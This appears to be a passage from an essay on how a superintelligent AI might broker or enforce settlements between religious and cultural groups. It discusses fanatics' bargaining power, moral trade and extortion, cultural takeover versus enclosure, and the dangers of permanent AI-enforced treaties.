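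A population of billions would probably include some people like this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents said that they would create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. They made up 11 to 14 percent of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The national samples were small, and the question was about evil people rather than heretics, so many respondents may have been thinking of murderers. Respondents could also agree without having to act on their answers.

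In the table, a missionary has almost no bargaining power because her neighbours would not much mind if she got her way. But they might mind a great deal, even though she wants to benefit them, if they believed that anyone who leaves their own faith goes to hell. They might then score a world in which everyone has joined her faith at −1,000, which would give her as much bargaining power over them as the fanatic has. They would have the same power over her if she feared their faith as much.

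Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a wish about another person unless it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This removes the fanatic's bargaining power. It is also more favourable to missionaries than Dworkin's distinction, which would leave out every wish about how other people live. But it is hard to decide what counts as concern for someone's well-being. Augustine sincerely wanted to help the Donatists when he defended using force against them. If the believer's motive is enough, the AI would have to count his wish. If the AI uses the neighbour's own idea of what is good for him, it may leave out the missionary's hope that the neighbour will convert. A drafter could avoid the problem by keeping the rule for wishes and separately banning force, whatever the motive.

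Another safeguard would allow only changes that leave nobody worse off, by their own standards, than if the AI had never existed. Cederborg wrote about the subject again in January 2025 and argued that a single believer could then block everything. In his example, Bob thinks a being as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would prefer no AI to one that neglects this duty, and any heretic would prefer no AI to one that punishes them. A critic estimated about a 20 percent chance that people like Bob would rule out every change. The critic thought this outcome could be avoided if Bob changed his mind on reflection, or if the AI created something unable to punish anyone. Cederborg answered that Bob would see creating such a thing as another way of letting heretics go unpunished.

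### Trading with people who want something different

Bargaining can also help groups with different values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, discusses moral trade, in which people exchange favours to make the world better by their own standards. If one person cares about recycling and another about litter, the first can stop littering in return for the second starting to recycle, and both will think the world has improved. Superintelligent assistants could find many more of these bargains, and might make contracts that nobody could break.

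People gain the most from trade when they want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other, even though the two of them seem to have more in common. Annie might hold her services in a forest that Claudia wants to protect, but Annie and Bob both think that nobody can worship two deities in a single act.

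The example assumes that Annie and Bob always want more worship and value each addition as much as the last. Two missionary faiths that valued converts this way would be in the same position, since each person who joins one is unavailable to the other. An equal split of 1,000 people would give each faith 500, the same number it could expect from a coin toss for all of them. Believers with limited aims are much easier to satisfy. A church that only needs everyone to hear the gospel once could offer an insular island community some of its own land in return for a single public meeting, and both might be content.

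In a future with many inhabited planets, a religion that wants as many believers as possible could settle empty worlds and raise its children there. This would not satisfy a religion that wants everyone to believe, because it would see each new planet of unbelievers as making things worse, however many planets of its own it had. Anyone drafting a settlement between groups should therefore ask whether each group cares about the number of believers or about the people who don't believe.

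Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought warn that threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover pays up. Even if nobody carries out such a threat, people with decent values may lose most of what they own, because they are less willing to threaten others in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a legal system able to prevent threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

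Universalist religions are especially vulnerable to extortion because they care about the souls of people outside their own communities. A ruler could demand money from a church in return for not raising a million children to despise the gospel, whereas an insular group would have little to fear from how he treats his own subjects. A treaty that punished extortion would protect the church, but someone would have to distinguish threats from ordinary refusals. For example, a ruler who has always kept missionaries out, and now offers to admit them for a fee, may say that he is only selling access.

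### Takeover by one culture and total enclosure

Ramsahoye describes possible futures by asking how well communities preserve their own cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | People and ideas cross borders easily | Borders keep people and ideas in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Communities preserve their cultures | A lasting balance of many cultures, which Ramsahoye hopes for | "Meta-dystopian enclosure", with every community closed and nobody able to leave |
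| Communities lose their cultures | "Mono-cultural takeover", with one culture everywhere | Cultural collapse, with little left to preserve and nothing new arriving |

A universalist religion that achieved its aim would count as a takeover, even if nobody had used force. Nozick would have allowed one way of life to spread everywhere by free choice, but Ramsahoye counts even a good society that everyone adopts as a failure, because it would leave out other things worth having. On this view, missionaries may persuade some people but not everyone. He thinks universalist groups might accept the arrangement anyway, because a secure place of their own is better than nothing. But he adds that they might only be pretending, and that it would be unpleasant to keep wanting to take over the world when they couldn't.

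Ramsahoye wants strong safeguards to contain expansionist cultures. If the means of spreading a culture became stronger than the means of resisting it, he writes, the other communities would have to exclude such cultures or even eliminate them. A missionary church has good reason to ask what this would mean for it before agreeing to the settlement. Ramsahoye also hopes that humanity might eventually agree on one universal morality that combines the best of every worldview. He wants people to reach it by consent, but a Muslim or a Christian might see it as a rival faith that seeks universal adherence.

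In his article, Aaron Aggarwal explains why it is hard to avoid both takeover and enclosure. A community that filters information and closes its borders to protect its culture also traps its members and cuts them off from ideas that might improve their lives. Reopening the borders brings back the danger of takeover. Aggarwal thinks a solution depends on whether communities can block some influences without blocking everything, a question he leaves open.

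Ramsahoye's scheme puts the movement of people and ideas on a single scale, although a treaty can separate them. Alexander's proposal would keep foreign broadcasts out but let anyone leave, so its communities would be sealed but not totally enclosed. A treaty could also distinguish between kinds of persuasion. Ramsahoye fears propaganda that an AI tailors to each listener's weaknesses. An open settlement could forbid it but admit human preachers and their books, just as the European Court of Human Rights distinguished bearing witness from improper pressure. Churches that think faith must be free could accept such a ban, provided it also covered a community's attempts to keep its own members.

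### A treaty that nobody can ever break

An unbeatable enforcer would remove the main weakness of a truce, which is that it depends on a balance of power between the sides. Lewis's treaty has this weakness because both sides keep it out of fear of each other. In the earlier calculation, whether a group kept a treaty depended on p, its estimate of its chance of winning a war. If p is zero, the group will keep any treaty it prefers to defeat, and it could grow for a thousand years without becoming a danger to its neighbours.

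Some believers would still fight, because p is their own estimate and they may expect God to help them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to rid the world of demons and more than twenty million people died. An AI could defeat such an army but might not be able to deter it.

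The greatest danger comes before the AI starts enforcing the settlement. A group that gives itself a 55 percent chance of seizing control of the AI would rather try than accept a sealed settlement that it scores at 50, though it would accept an open one at 60. Permanence also lowers both scores if the group had been counting on better terms later. It gives believers who care about outsiders' salvation more reason to fight too, because more generations are at stake. In the earlier example, an invasion that saved 300 people in each of ten generations was worthwhile if salvation was worth about 333,000 good years of life to each person. Over a thousand generations, the threshold falls to about 3,333 years. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting instructions, but permanently closed borders would give some believers a strong one.

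When a human government shuts out missionaries, their church can wait for the policy to change. Japan banned Christianity in 1614 and killed or expelled its missionaries. In 1865 a French priest in Nagasaki met villagers whose families had practised the faith in secret for some 250 years, and the government stopped enforcing the ban in 1873. If an AI had enforced the ban forever, the priest would never have arrived. A believer who could tolerate a closed border that might open one day may be unable to sign a treaty that keeps it closed permanently, because she would be giving up the duty to preach on behalf of every later generation of her church.

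Yudkowsky had a related worry about giving each person their own wish from the start. He thought this might be a good place for humanity to end up but a bad place to begin, because nobody could correct the rules that kept people's wishes apart. He called it a "one-way hatch". A permanent archipelago has the same defect, because any mistake in its rules about children, exit or preaching would last as long as the enforcer did.

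If communities could amend the whole treaty, a growing religion could hope to outvote its neighbours and rewrite it. A safer arrangement would make the ban on force and the right to leave permanent but let the adults of each community decide, once in a generation, whether to admit missionaries. Outside groups could not gain a vote in that decision by growing, and a mission shut out at the start could still hope to be admitted later. An insular community might dislike this arrangement because it could never be sure that its grandchildren would keep missionaries out.
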